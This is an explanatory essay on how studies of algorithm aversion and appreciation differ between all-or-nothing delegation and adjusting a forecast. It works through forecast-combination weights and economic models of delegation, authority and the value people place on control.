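# Delegating to an algorithm or adjusting its forecast: what each choice shows about trust

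## How delegating to an algorithm differs from adjusting its forecast

Psychologists, economists and computer scientists study how far people rely on algorithms by giving participants a decision to make and a machine's forecast to help. Many of these studies use one of two designs. In one, the participant makes a single, final choice between the algorithm and human judgment. In the other, the participant sees the algorithm's forecast, may change it, and continues to receive forecasts for later decisions. Researchers have drawn conclusions about trust from both designs, and those conclusions often conflict.

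A forecasting task in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) shows the contrast. Participants estimated the percentiles that 20 real high-school seniors had reached on a standardised maths test. A student at the 70th percentile had beaten about 70% of test takers. Participants saw nine facts about each student and could get help from a statistical model, which analysts had built using the same nine facts about thousands of seniors. The researchers told everyone that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and they paid up to $5 for accuracy.

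Suppose a participant reads a student's record and predicts the 70th percentile, while the model predicts the 50th. In one group, participants chose before seeing the 20 students whether to use the model's forecasts or their own, and they could not change the model's. This student's official forecast would therefore be either 50 or 70. A second group made the same choice, but those who chose the model could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, so this student's forecast could be as high as 60. In a third group, those who chose the model could replace 10 of its 20 forecasts with their own and had to leave the other 10 unchanged. The fourth group did not choose between the model and their own forecasts. They saw the model's forecast of 50 beside the student's record and entered any number they liked.

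Psychologists who study advice use another arrangement, in which the participant writes down a forecast of 70, sees the model's forecast of 50, and then gives a final answer. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, ran most of their experiments this way, with other estimation tasks. A participant who ends at 64 has moved 6 of the 20 points towards the model, which gives a weight on advice of 30%. With the same opinion of the model, that person might well have kept their own forecasts in the all-or-nothing group and been recorded as rejecting the model.

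### The terms

"Algorithm" is a broad word in this field. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, used it for any evidence-based forecasting formula or rule, including statistical models, decision rules and all other mechanical ways of forecasting. The term also covers AI models and procedures that make decisions, such as software that sets prices. Laypeople seem to mean something similar. When Logg and colleagues collected definitions from 226 experimental participants and business students, 42% wrote about equations or calculations and another 26% described a step-by-step procedure.

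In all-or-nothing delegation, a person hands a decision, or a series of decisions, to the algorithm and has no right to change its output. Adjustment means changing the output before it takes effect, by a limited or an unlimited amount. An override replaces the output in a particular case, but the person continues to receive the algorithm's output in later cases. These distinctions are less clear outside the laboratory. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) cites a large e-commerce firm as an example of full delegation because its algorithms set prices by default, yet staff there can still overwrite a price. The paper contrasts this with hotel pricing, where the algorithm only recommends a room rate to a manager.

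Three more terms describe what a person does with an available algorithm. Access means being able to see its output, whether or not the person follows it. Adoption is the choice to use the algorithm at all. Adherence is how closely the person's final decision follows the output once they have adopted the algorithm.

People can adopt an algorithm without adhering to its suggestions. In one version of the pricing experiment by Normann and colleagues, participants played competing firms and decided at the start of each game whether to have an algorithm suggest their prices. For those who said yes, the suggested price was already filled in each round, but a participant could adopt the algorithm and then type over every suggestion. In the student task, the group with free use of the model had no adoption decision to make, so only adherence can be measured. Dietvorst and colleagues in 2016 defined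 "using an algorithm" as giving its forecast some positive weight, which is a matter of degree, even though the result they put first was a yes-or-no choice.

A similar distinction applies to AI systems that can carry out tasks as well as give advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, a 2026 study, separates choosing an adviser to consult from authorising it to act. It compares the advisers people pick when they want advice with those they would pick for hypothetical tasks in which the adviser is consulted, drafts something or acts for them.

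### Trust and reliance

Adoption and adherence are different from trust. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They treat reliance as behaviour. In their account, beliefs about the machine shape the attitude, and the attitude shapes an intention, but circumstances often prevent people from acting on it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill can also change what people do without changing their opinion of the machine.

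Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental studies, that people may also have to rely on a system they do not much trust. They note that counting how often people agree with an AI can mislead as a measure of reliance, because someone whose answer matches the AI's may have followed it or may have thought the same thing all along.

People's stated beliefs about an algorithm predict whether they delegate to it, but do not fully determine the choice. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants who believed more strongly that an AI would be correct were substantially more likely to hand decisions to it. The link was strongest in a grammar task and much weaker in an image task, where people often delegated anyway. But among participants who told Dietvorst and colleagues in 2015 that they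 were equally confident in the model and the human forecaster, a majority bet on the human. Treating those bets as a direct measure of trust in the model's accuracy would therefore understate the confidence participants reported.

### Where the designs differ

Five features separate the designs, and each could change measured reliance even if trust stayed the same.

Some choices bind a person for a whole series of decisions. In the 2015 experiments with business-school applicants, participants chose whether the model's estimates or a human's would count for all 10 official forecasts. Someone who thought the model better on seven applicants and themselves better on three could not act on that view. (Two other experiments in the same paper had only one official forecast, so they did not have this problem.) The pricing game with recommendations has both kinds of choice, since participants decide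 once per game whether to adopt the algorithm but set the price every round. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* notes that most of the evidence on how people respond to algorithms comes from one-off choices, although people increasingly consult algorithms repeatedly.

People who choose an algorithm may then be allowed to change its forecasts freely, within a cap, or not at all. Dietvorst and colleagues tested caps of 10, 5 and 2 percentiles. They reasoned that people might accept an algorithm they know to be imperfect if they could step in when they suspect a mistake. People's changes often make forecasts worse, but a tight cap limits how much worse, and if it still persuades many more people to start from the model's number, accuracy could improve overall. When the researchers loosened the cap, they detected no rise in adoption, the share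 of people who chose the model, but adherence fell, as those who chose it moved further from its forecasts.

It also matters what people have seen when they choose. In the 2015 experiments, some participants had seen the model's forecasts for earlier cases and the true outcomes, so they knew its record. But none of them could see its forecast for a new applicant before deciding whether to use it, as people can in advice-taking experiments. The order in those experiments still matters, because seeing a forecast before forming a view may pull people's answers towards it, and no one can tell afterwards what they would have said alone. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had people decide before seeing the AI's advice. Four showed the advice from the start, some of them in papers that used both orders.

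Delegating and adjusting also differ in what people give up when they turn the algorithm down. In the 2016 student task, people who refused the model worked without seeing its forecasts. In the 2015 experiments, they saw each forecast only after entering their own and could not use it. In both cases, refusing the model meant giving up both its control over the result and the information in its forecast. When everyone sees the advice, a person can keep the information and refuse the control. This seems to be the most important of the five differences, since a sensible person could want either without the other.

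Participants who do not delegate to the algorithm usually have to decide for themselves. Logg and colleagues object that a choice between the algorithm and oneself cannot separate distrust of algorithms from too much faith in one's own judgment. People also discount advice from other humans. In one of their 2015 experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues made another participant's forecasts the alternative. Participants bet on the model more often than when the alternative was their own forecasts, though the researchers caution against relying on a comparison between separate experiments. *Putting a human in the loop* also had participants choose between an algorithm and another person. They knew that the two were equally accurate on average, and they took the algorithm in 66% of choices even when they could not adjust its recommendation.

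Four typical designs are the 2015 applicant forecasts, the student task with a 10-percentile cap, the pricing game with recommendations, and the advice-taking task.

| Design | When the person chooses | Change allowed | Output seen before choosing | Output seen by those who decline | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing delegation (applicants) | Once for 10 forecasts | None | No, though some know its record | Yes, but too late to use | Own forecasts; another person's in one experiment |
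| Limited adjustment (student scores) | Once for 20 forecasts | Up to 10 percentiles each | No | No | Own forecasts |
| Advice open to override (pricing) | Adoption once per game, price every round | Any | Not before adoption, but before each price | No | Own prices |
| Advice shown to everyone (estimates) | Every estimate | Any | Yes, after a first estimate | Nobody can decline to see it | Own first estimate |

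### The conflicting findings

Algorithm aversion became well known through experiments in which people made a one-time choice between a model and a human forecaster. Those who had seen the model make mistakes often bet on the human, even when the human was less accurate. When people can see the algorithm's forecast as they make their own, researchers often find that they rely on it substantially, and sometimes too much. Logg and colleagues gave people identical advice, labelled as coming from either an algorithm or other people. People moved further towards the advice when it was labelled as an algorithm's, a pattern the researchers called algorithm appreciation. In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (2026), Hanaki, Mao and colleagues sold stock-price forecasts to participants, who paid most for the algorithm's and relied on them as heavily as on an expert's, although the algorithm did no better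 than the other sources. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, cites work by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people combined their own judgment with an algorithm's. They relied on the algorithm too much when their own insight was worth more, and too little when it was worth less.

In the famous 2015 study, most participants who knew nothing of the model's record chose the model, so the result is narrower than its reputation. Logg and colleagues complain that later authors cite the paper as proof of a general dislike of algorithms. According to *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, some scholars use the term "algorithm aversion" only when the algorithm is recognisably the better option, while others use it whenever people disapprove of the algorithm, better or not. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared samples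 from the United States Military Academy and the general public and found that both groups rejected correct advice (about 45% of the time in one sample and 44% in the other) more often than they followed incorrect advice.

However, the study design itself matters. In earlier studies where people forecast from a list of facts, they favoured algorithmic forecasts until they got feedback on outcomes and human forecasts afterwards. In studies where they extended a series of past values, the pattern was reversed. Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, noticed that the first group of studies had people choose between forecasts, while the second had them take advice. When they had people choose in the second kind of task as well, the difference disappeared.

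People in a single experiment can also prefer one source of advice without relying on it more when they revise their forecasts. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, report that people's preference for a source does not predict whether or how they use its advice. In *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025), participants forecasting geopolitical events first picked an adviser and then decided whether to revise their forecast. They tended to pick advice that combined human and algorithmic input, but their revisions did not differ by the adviser they had picked.

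## A simple model of what each choice reveals

People who care only about accuracy will treat the same algorithm differently in the two designs, even if their opinion of it never changes. Simple forecasting theory predicts how their behaviour will differ. The theory leaves out pride, habit and the wish to be in charge, so those motives are needed only to explain behaviour that departs from its predictions.

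### The two rules

Suppose a participant in the student task wants to keep squared error as low as possible. Squared error is the distance between a forecast and the true value, multiplied by itself, so a miss of 20 percentiles counts four times as much as a miss of 10. (The experimenters actually paid for low absolute error. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, say that the choice of measure can change the size of results like these but not which strategy comes out ahead.)

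Three numbers describe the participant's position. The participant's error spread, s_h, is the standard deviation of their forecast errors, roughly the size of a typical miss. The algorithm's error spread, s_a, is defined the same way. The error correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the two sets of errors move together. It is positive if the participant and the algorithm tend to overrate and underrate the same students. A positive correlation seems likely in the student task, since both worked from the same nine facts.

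The model assumes that both sources are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero over many cases. Each source's average squared error is then the square of its error spread. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) points out that under squared error, only the averages, spreads and correlations of the errors affect the best combination, so the model needs no finer detail.

Under all-or-nothing delegation, the participant's average squared error is s_a² if they hand over the forecasts and s_h² if they keep them. Delegating is best whenever s_a is below s_h, regardless of the correlation or the size of the gap.

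Someone who can adjust freely may settle anywhere between the two forecasts. Let w be the weight on the algorithm, which is the weight on advice that psychologists measure. The final forecast is w times the algorithm's number plus (1 − w) times the participant's own. Its error is the same mixture of the two errors, with an average square of

w²·s_a² + (1 − w)²·s_h² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s_h·s_a

Plotted against w, this is a U-shaped curve. Its slope is zero at the lowest point, and solving for that point gives

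best w = (s_h² − r·s_h·s_a) / (s_h² + s_a² − 2r·s_h·s_a)

The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) credits the method to Bates and Granger, who published it for pairs of forecasts in 1969. *Combination of Forecasts*, a set of university lecture notes, works through the proof. The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. The fraction is the slope of a regression line. For each percentile by which the forecasts differ, it gives how far the truth lies, on average, from the participant's forecast towards the algorithm's.

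As an example, suppose s_h is 25, s_a is 20 and r is 0.4. If errors follow a bell curve, a spread of 20 means the model is off by about 16 percentiles on average, close to the 17.5 that the researchers reported for theirs. Since r·s_h·s_a is 200, the best weight is (625 − 200) / (625 + 400 − 400) = 425/625 = 0.68. A participant who predicts the 70th percentile when the model predicts the 50th should therefore move 13.6 points toward the model's forecast and answer 56.4. Over many students, this participant has an error spread of 25 when working alone, 20 when delegating and about 18.3 when combining the two forecasts.

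The weight does not have to be exactly 0.68, because any weight between 0.36 and 1 beats delegating. A plain average of the two forecasts gives an error spread of about 18.9. The participant in the earlier example who moved from 70 to 64 used a weight of 0.3. Using that weight every time gives an error spread of about 20.6, which is slightly worse than delegating but much better than ignoring the algorithm.

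### What a yes-or-no answer leaves out

Now hold the algorithm's spread at 20 and the correlation at 0.4, and let the participant's own skill vary.

| Own error spread | Best one-time choice | Error spread after that choice | Best weight on the algorithm | Error spread when combining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Own forecasts | 19 | 0.46 | 16.3 |
| 21 | Algorithm | 20 | 0.54 | 17.1 |
| 25 | Algorithm | 20 | 0.68 | 18.3 |
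| 40 | Algorithm | 20 | 0.94 | 19.9 |

In the one-time choice, a participant with a spread of 21 delegates fully and one with a spread of 19 doesn't delegate at all, even though the algorithm is the same. The best weight on the algorithm's forecast differs much less, at 0.54 for the first and 0.46 for the second. An experimenter who sees only the choices would classify these two people as opposites, although they would use the algorithm almost identically if they could mix the forecasts. The experimenter would also group the person at 21 with the person at 40, who should follow the algorithm almost completely.

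A change in beliefs about the algorithm can have the same effect. Someone with a spread of 21 who sees the algorithm make a few mistakes, and raises their estimate of its spread from 20 to 22, should stop delegating, even though their best weight again falls only from 0.54 to 0.46. If many participants start near the threshold, a modest loss of confidence could produce a large fall in the percentage who delegate.

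The choice alone also shows little about how much accuracy a person loses by choosing wrongly. Keeping their own forecasts raises the error spread by one percentile for a person with a spread of 21 and doubles it for a person with a spread of 40. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) make a related criticism of studies that classify each decision as correct or incorrect reliance, because this measure treats a wrong pick between two nearly equal sources like a wrong pick between very unequal ones. They propose measuring the payoff people lose instead.

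### Why a right to adjust is worth having

A person with a free right to adjust can still leave every forecast alone, which is the same as delegating (a weight of 1 on the algorithm), or replace every forecast with their own (a weight of 0). The best weight does at least as well as either, so a free right to adjust never harms someone who uses it well. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) prove the matching result about information, that access to an AI's signal cannot hurt a person who combines it optimally with what they know.

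In the two-forecast model, the right to adjust nearly always has some value. For someone who would otherwise delegate, it has none only when r equals s_a divided by s_h, which is 0.8 in the main example, because the best weight on the algorithm's forecast is then exactly 1. At higher correlations that weight exceeds 1, so the best forecast lies beyond the algorithm's, on the side away from the participant's own. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues give the general condition in *The forecast combination puzzle*: the best weights stay between 0 and 1 only if the correlation is below the ratio of the smaller spread to the larger.

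Preferring an adjustable algorithm is therefore not a sign of distrust. Even the person with a spread of 40, who correctly thinks the algorithm is twice as accurate as they are, should take the right to adjust if they give up nothing for it. But they shouldn't give up much, because adjusting cuts their error spread by only about 0.1 percentiles, compared with nearly 3 for the person with a spread of 21. How much someone would give up to keep the right is better evidence of their trust than whether they want it.

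Limited rights to adjust forecasts can change adoption in the same way. Consider the person with a spread of 19, who should turn down an unchangeable algorithm with a spread of 20. Suppose that errors follow a bell curve and that those who refuse the algorithm never see its forecasts, as in the student task. If this person may adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, adopting the algorithm gives an error spread of about 17.1, so they should accept, even though their opinion of the algorithm hasn't changed. With a cap of 2 percentiles, the spread would be about 19.2, slightly worse than working alone, so they should refuse again. Yet Dietvorst and colleagues detected no difference in adoption between caps of 10 and 2. This hints at some motive besides accuracy, though only people close to the threshold should have responded to the cap.

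The right to adjust is more useful when the assumption of unbiased errors fails. Suppose the algorithm's forecasts run 15 percentiles too high on average, with a spread of 20 around that. Its average squared error is 225 + 400 = 625, the same as that of a person whose forecasts are unbiased and have a spread of 25. Someone who knows about the bias can subtract 15 from each forecast if they are allowed to adjust, but not if they delegate.

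Adjusting the forecast is also more useful when people know something the algorithm does not. Suppose a manager's error spread is usually 30 but falls to 10 in the few cases where they have inside information, while the algorithm's is always 20 and the errors are unrelated. The best weight on the algorithm is 0.69 in the ordinary cases and 0.2 in the special ones. A manager who has to make a single choice for the whole series cannot vary the weight in this way.

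This model assumes that nothing discourages people from adjusting a forecast they disagree with, but at work something often does. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) models caseworkers in homelessness services who can override a default placement. Their overrides depend on scarce housing slots and draw scrutiny from managers, and using one today makes it harder to use one tomorrow. If a few rare cases offer very large gains, a sensible caseworker saves overrides for them and accepts the default over smaller disagreements. Such a caseworker follows the default more often than they agree with it. In the student task, the group with a limited number of replacements faced a mild version of this problem.

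### What turning the algorithm down can mean

Three participants might refuse to delegate to an algorithm whose true error spread is 20, each for a different reason. The first distrusts it because they think its spread is 30. The second believes its spread is 20 but thinks their own is 15, when it is really 25. The third has both figures right but keeps the decision because they like to decide. The control premium is economists' term for the expected reward people will give up to make the decision themselves. Someone might also keep deciding because they want to learn the task, which would benefit them only later.

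All three of these people give the same answer, but only the first has a low opinion of the algorithm. If participants in the 2016 student task believed the researchers' figure for the model's average error, then who refused must have depended in good part on how good they thought their own forecasts were, or on how much they wanted to make the forecasts themselves.

The choice is harder still to interpret when participants who don't delegate can't see the algorithm's forecasts. The participant with a spread of 19 would like to give the algorithm a weight of 0.46 but has to choose between 1 and 0. They choose 0, although they could have reached an error spread of 16.3 if they had seen the forecasts.

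What people lose by refusing to delegate also affects how many refuse. Suppose the experimenters had let those who kept control see and use the algorithm's forecasts. The participant with a spread of 25 could then reach 18.3 by keeping control, compared with 20 by delegating. Nearly everyone who cared only about accuracy and could combine forecasts well should then have refused to delegate. An experimenter would be badly wrong to read those refusals as distrust, so the percentage who delegate means little without knowing what the others could see.

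Economists face this problem whenever they infer beliefs from behaviour. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, points out that observed choices may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations, and recommends asking people directly for their subjective probabilities. In the student task, that would mean asking participants how far off they expect each source to be before they choose. Dietvorst and colleagues did ask participants to estimate the average error of each source, but only after they had finished forecasting.

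### What a weight on the algorithm leaves open

A weight carries more information than a yes or no, but it still can't distinguish distrust of the algorithm from overconfidence, because several beliefs determine that one number. For the participant who should use 0.68 but uses 0.3, either of two mistaken beliefs would make 0.3 the right weight. They may think the algorithm's spread is about 32 instead of 20, or they may judge the algorithm's spread correctly but think their own is about 15.6 instead of 25.

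People may also have goals besides accuracy. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models workers who forecast an outcome using private information and an algorithm's signal, while observers judge their ability by how they use that signal. Low-skill workers would forecast best by following the algorithm, but they sometimes override it because following it could reveal that they have little to add. They know the algorithm is better, so a low weight from them is not evidence of distrust. A high weight can also mislead, since a person may copy the algorithm's number just to save effort.

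People may also adjust badly. For squared error and similar measures, Amin and colleagues show that the gain from an AI's advice equals the value of the information it adds, minus a penalty for using it imperfectly. In the main example, perfect use of the algorithm cuts average squared error from 625 to 336, a gain of 289. Using a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.68 reduces the gain by about 90, to 199. If the penalty exceeds the value of the information, the person would have done better without the advice.

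Misjudging relative skill does surprisingly little damage when a judge can mix their own estimate with an adviser's. Bednarik and Schultze study a judge and an adviser whose errors are unrelated, and they let the judge misjudge the ratio of the two error variances. Suppose the adviser's variance is half the judge's, but the judge's estimate of the ratio is three times too favourable to themselves. The judge then believes they are the better forecaster, so in a one-time choice they reject the advice and gain nothing. If they can mix the estimates, they give the advice a weight of 0.4 instead of the optimal two-thirds, and their error variance still falls by 56%, compared with 50% under full delegation.

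In this model, choosing beats weighting only when one source is far better and the judge recognises which one but badly underestimates the gap. If the adviser's error variance is one-eighth of the judge's, the same overconfident judge would correctly pick the adviser and cut their error variance by 87.5%, compared with about 86% from weighting.

Inconsistency can do more harm. Claeskens and colleagues find that when forecasters have to estimate weights from data, the resulting variation in the weights usually raises the error of the combined forecast. The same arithmetic applies to a person whose weight varies from case to case for no good reason. If the weight used by the participant in the main example averages the ideal 0.68 but has a standard deviation of 0.32, the entire advantage over delegation disappears.

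People can also double count evidence. Amin and colleagues model people who treat the AI's recommendation as independent evidence even when it rests on facts they have already considered. Suppose a person has an error spread of 16, and an algorithm with a spread of 20 draws only on things the person already knows. In their framework, this means the errors have a correlation of 0.8, and the best weight on the algorithm is zero. Someone who judges the accuracy of both sources correctly but assumes their errors are unrelated will give the algorithm a weight of 0.39, which raises their error spread from 16 without the advice to about 16.7 with it.

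Using the same weight every time can also lead to errors if the person's knowledge varies. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* proposes that people tend to do this, whether or not they have valuable information of their own. The manager with inside information would then give the algorithm a weight of 0.69 when the right weight is 0.2. The manager's error spread would be about 14, compared with 10 from ignoring the algorithm and 9 from using the right weight.

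Experiments suggest that these penalties are large enough to matter. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that giving professional radiologists AI predictions did not improve their performance on average. In their third experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues assigned some participants to adjust a model's forecasts freely and others to use them unchanged. Those who could adjust the forecasts made larger errors, even though they could have left the forecasts alone.

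An average weight can hide this kind of failure. A participant who always takes the midpoint of the two forecasts has an average weight of 0.5, and so does one who copies the algorithm at random half the time and ignores it the other half. With the numbers from the main example, their error spreads are about 18.9 and 22.6, respectively. The second pattern is plausible. Bednarik and Schultze describe experiments by Soll and Larrick in which people either kept their own estimate or fully adopted the advice in nearly half of cases.

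Guo and colleagues address a similar problem in tasks where people must pick one of two recommendations. They define reliance as the probability of following the AI when it disagrees with the person, and they separate the loss from relying too much or too little overall from the loss from relying in the wrong cases. Suppose the AI is more likely to be right in six of ten disagreements, and two people each follow it six times. The first follows it in those six cases. The second follows it in three of them and in three of the four where their own answer was more likely to be right. Both have the same, appropriate level of measured reliance, but the second person chose the answer less likely to be right in six of the ten cases.

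## Economic models of authority, control and learning

In the two-forecast model, only accuracy matters. Economists who study delegation usually start instead from a conflict of interest. A principal, such as a company's board, has the right to decide and can hand a decision to an agent, such as a manager, who knows more but wants something slightly different. These models give reasons for keeping or giving up control that have little to do with the agent's accuracy.

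### Delegating within a permitted range

Bengt Holmström set out the basic problem in *On The Theory of Delegation*, and Anesi and Seidmann (2011) restate his benchmark case in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*. The case could describe a company and a department head who must settle on a budget between 0 and 100. The company's ideal budget is equally likely to lie anywhere on that scale, and only the department head knows where. The department head always wants a fixed amount more than that. The company cannot pay for honesty, but it can announce in advance which budgets it will allow, and the department head then picks one. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the chosen budget and its own ideal.

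Holmström's answer is to set a ceiling and allow any budget up to it. Suppose the department head always wants 30 more than the right budget. The ceiling then matters only when the right budget is above the ceiling minus 30, because otherwise the department head would stay under it anyway. Whenever it matters, the department head chooses the ceiling, so the best ceiling is the average of the right budgets in those cases. These budgets run from the ceiling minus 30 up to 100, and their average equals the ceiling only if the ceiling is 70. With a bias of 10, the best ceiling would be 90, so the agent should have less freedom the further apart the two sides' wishes are.

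Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, show that the best set of options to permit is an unbroken range if the two sides' preferences are close enough. In other cases, the principal may do better to forbid options in the middle. Anesi and Seidmann give the example of juries, which may settle on a lesser charge when the evidence for a serious one is unclear. Judges rule out this compromise by telling jurors to convict on a charge only if they agree that the defendant committed that offence. A workplace that lets staff accept or reject an algorithm's output, but not edit it, also removes the middle options.

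A rule such as "change the forecast by at most 10 points" also sets a permitted range, with the human as the agent. If the model predicts the 50th percentile, the person may choose anything from 40 to 60. The range narrows to the algorithm's own number under full delegation to the algorithm and includes every number under free adjustment. Unlike Holmström's ceiling, this range moves with the algorithm's forecast and is meant to limit human error, since both sides want an accurate forecast.

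The range can do this surprisingly well. In the main example, the participant has an error spread of 25, the algorithm has a spread of 20, and the correlation is 0.4. If the participant is so sure of their own judgment that they move every forecast as far towards their own as the rules allow, their error spread with no cap is 25. If errors follow a bell curve, a cap of 10 points reduces it to about 18.8, close to the 18.3 that perfect weighting would achieve, and the best cap is about 8 points. For someone who already weighted the two forecasts perfectly, a cap of 10 would raise the spread only to about 18.5.

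A cap also hides information from an experimenter. If the highest forecast allowed is 60, a participant who wants to answer 62 and one who wants to answer 90 will both enter 60, so their opinions of the algorithm look the same from their final forecasts.

### Keeping authority and listening to advice

The company could also keep the decision and ask the department head for advice, but the department head has a reason to exaggerate. With a bias of 10, the most informative advice that the department head has no reason to fake is whether the right budget is above or below 30. The company would then choose 65 if told "above" and 15 if told "below". If the right budget is exactly 30, the department head wants 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, and so gains nothing by lying. With a bias of 30, no advice is credible and the company might as well choose 50.

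| What the company does | Typical miss with a bias of 10 | Typical miss with a bias of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Decides alone | 28.9 | 28.9 |
| Keeps the decision and listens to advice | 17.6 | 28.9 |
| Lets the department head choose freely | 10 | 30 |
| Sets the best ceiling | 9.3 | 23.2 |

The typical miss is the square root of the average squared distance from the company's ideal. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows the same pattern more generally. A principal should delegate a decision to a better-informed agent, rather than make it on the agent's advice, unless their conflict of interest is large compared with the principal's uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off, except when the conflict is extreme.

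These results don't carry over directly to an algorithm that gives advice. A regression formula produces the same forecast whether or not anyone can overrule it, so a person who keeps the decision loses none of the information. Dessein's main reason for delegating therefore doesn't apply, though it could if a supplier tuned an algorithm to its own interests and expected users to discount the output.

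### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a principal and an agent each put effort into learning the payoffs of possible projects. A principal who learns them chooses the project they prefer. A principal who learns nothing approves whatever an informed agent proposes, because a blind choice would probably be worse, so the agent has real authority even though the principal keeps formal authority.

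Suppose the principal's favourite project is worth 100 to the principal and the agent's favourite is worth 80 to the principal on average. The principal becomes informed 20% of the time, and the agent 50% of the time. Leaving out the cost of effort, a principal who keeps formal authority has an expected payoff of 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 80 = 52. The agent's proposal goes through in 40% of cases, twice as often as the principal makes an informed choice. Giving up formal authority would lower the principal's expected payoff to 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 50 if the agent worked no harder. But an agent has more reason to investigate when nobody can overrule the result. If the agent's chance of becoming informed rises to 80%, the principal's expected payoff is 68.

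A person supervising an algorithm can easily end up as the uninformed principal. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to the agent. A supervisor with hundreds of recommendations and no time to investigate them will approve nearly all of them, and the records will look as if the supervisor trusted the system greatly. The argument that agents work harder when they have more authority applies mainly to the humans in such an arrangement, since a fixed formula performs the same however much authority it has. Staff who expect a system to overrule them have less reason to look closely at a case.

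Aghion and Tirole also describe contingent delegation, in which the agent acts without prior approval and the principal can step in afterwards at a cost. If stepping in costs 10, a sensible principal changes a decision only when the expected gain is at least 10. Many workplace overrides take effort or need a written explanation, so supervisors, like the homelessness caseworkers, probably let small disagreements pass.

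### What people pay to stay in control

In all these models, people want control only for the outcomes it brings, but experiments suggest that many people also want it for its own sake.

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) had participants choose between a bet that paid if they answered a quiz question correctly and one that paid if a partner did. The researchers separately asked participants how likely they thought success was in each case. Given those beliefs, participants would have maximised their expected earnings by betting on themselves in 56.4% of decisions, but they did so in 64.9%. The average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of expected earnings from the bets to stay in control.

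Overconfidence is unlikely to explain the gap, because the 56.4% already reflects any inflated beliefs participants reported. The method is therefore a good way to distinguish between two of the people who refuse an algorithm in the earlier example, the one who overrates their own forecasts and the one who simply likes to decide. Someone in the student task who expected to earn $3 by delegating and had a control premium of 10% would refuse to delegate unless they expected their own forecasts to earn less than $2.70.

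Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured the value of control without relying on a comparison with stated beliefs. In the first part of their experiment, principals could keep a decision or delegate it to another participant, the agent. They stated how favourable the agent's choice had to be before they would delegate. At that threshold, a principal should be indifferent between keeping control and giving it up. The researchers therefore had two lotteries, one with control and one without, that the principal had treated as equally good.

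In the second part, the same people put a cash value on each lottery, with no decision right attached. Someone who cares only about outcomes should value the two equally. If a principal values the delegation lottery at 66 and the control lottery at 57, the difference of 9 is the extra amount they had demanded for giving up the right to decide. A large majority of participants valued decision rights beyond their practical benefit.

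The alternative in both experiments was another person, so people might value control differently when the alternative is an algorithm. A later study, *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020), adapted the design of Bartling and colleagues in France and Japan to separate three motives: independence from other people, power over them, and self-reliance, meaning the wish to carry out one's own decision. Only self-reliance had a significant effect in either country. A dislike of being subject to someone else's will would matter little with a formula, but the wish to carry out one's own decision could be just as strong. A small right to adjust might partly satisfy that wish, which would fit the finding that a cap of 2 percentiles attracted about as many people as a cap of 10.

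### When a recommendation makes disagreement costly

The control premium lowers reliance, but other motives raise it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a person who faces an extra personal penalty for a mistake made by going against an algorithm's recommendation. A judge, for example, might fear a backlash after releasing a defendant whom the algorithm recommended jailing. The same effect could be purely psychological, if people treat the recommendation as a reference point and feel losses relative to it more strongly than gains.

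Suppose that releasing a defendant who then offends or misses their court date causes a loss of 3, and jailing one who would have done neither causes a loss of 1. To minimise the expected loss, a judge should release a defendant if the chance of either is at most 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. Now suppose the algorithm recommends jail, and the judge would suffer an extra loss of 2 if a release went wrong. The threshold falls to 1/(1 + 3 + 2), or about 17%. A judge who puts the risk at 20% after considering the recommendation will jail the defendant, despite believing that release would be better for everyone else.

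McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate the consequences with a simple case. The judge and the algorithm each see a different number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the defendant will cause trouble if the numbers add up to at least 1. The algorithm recommends jail when its number is above 0.5. With the costs above, their formulas give these results.

| Judge's situation | How often the judge follows a jail recommendation | Average cost to society |
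|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | – | 0.375 |
| Recommendation, no extra cost for deviating | 87.5% | 0.188 |
| Recommendation, extra cost of 2 | 91.7% | 0.191 |
| Recommendation, unlimited extra cost | 100% | 0.219 |

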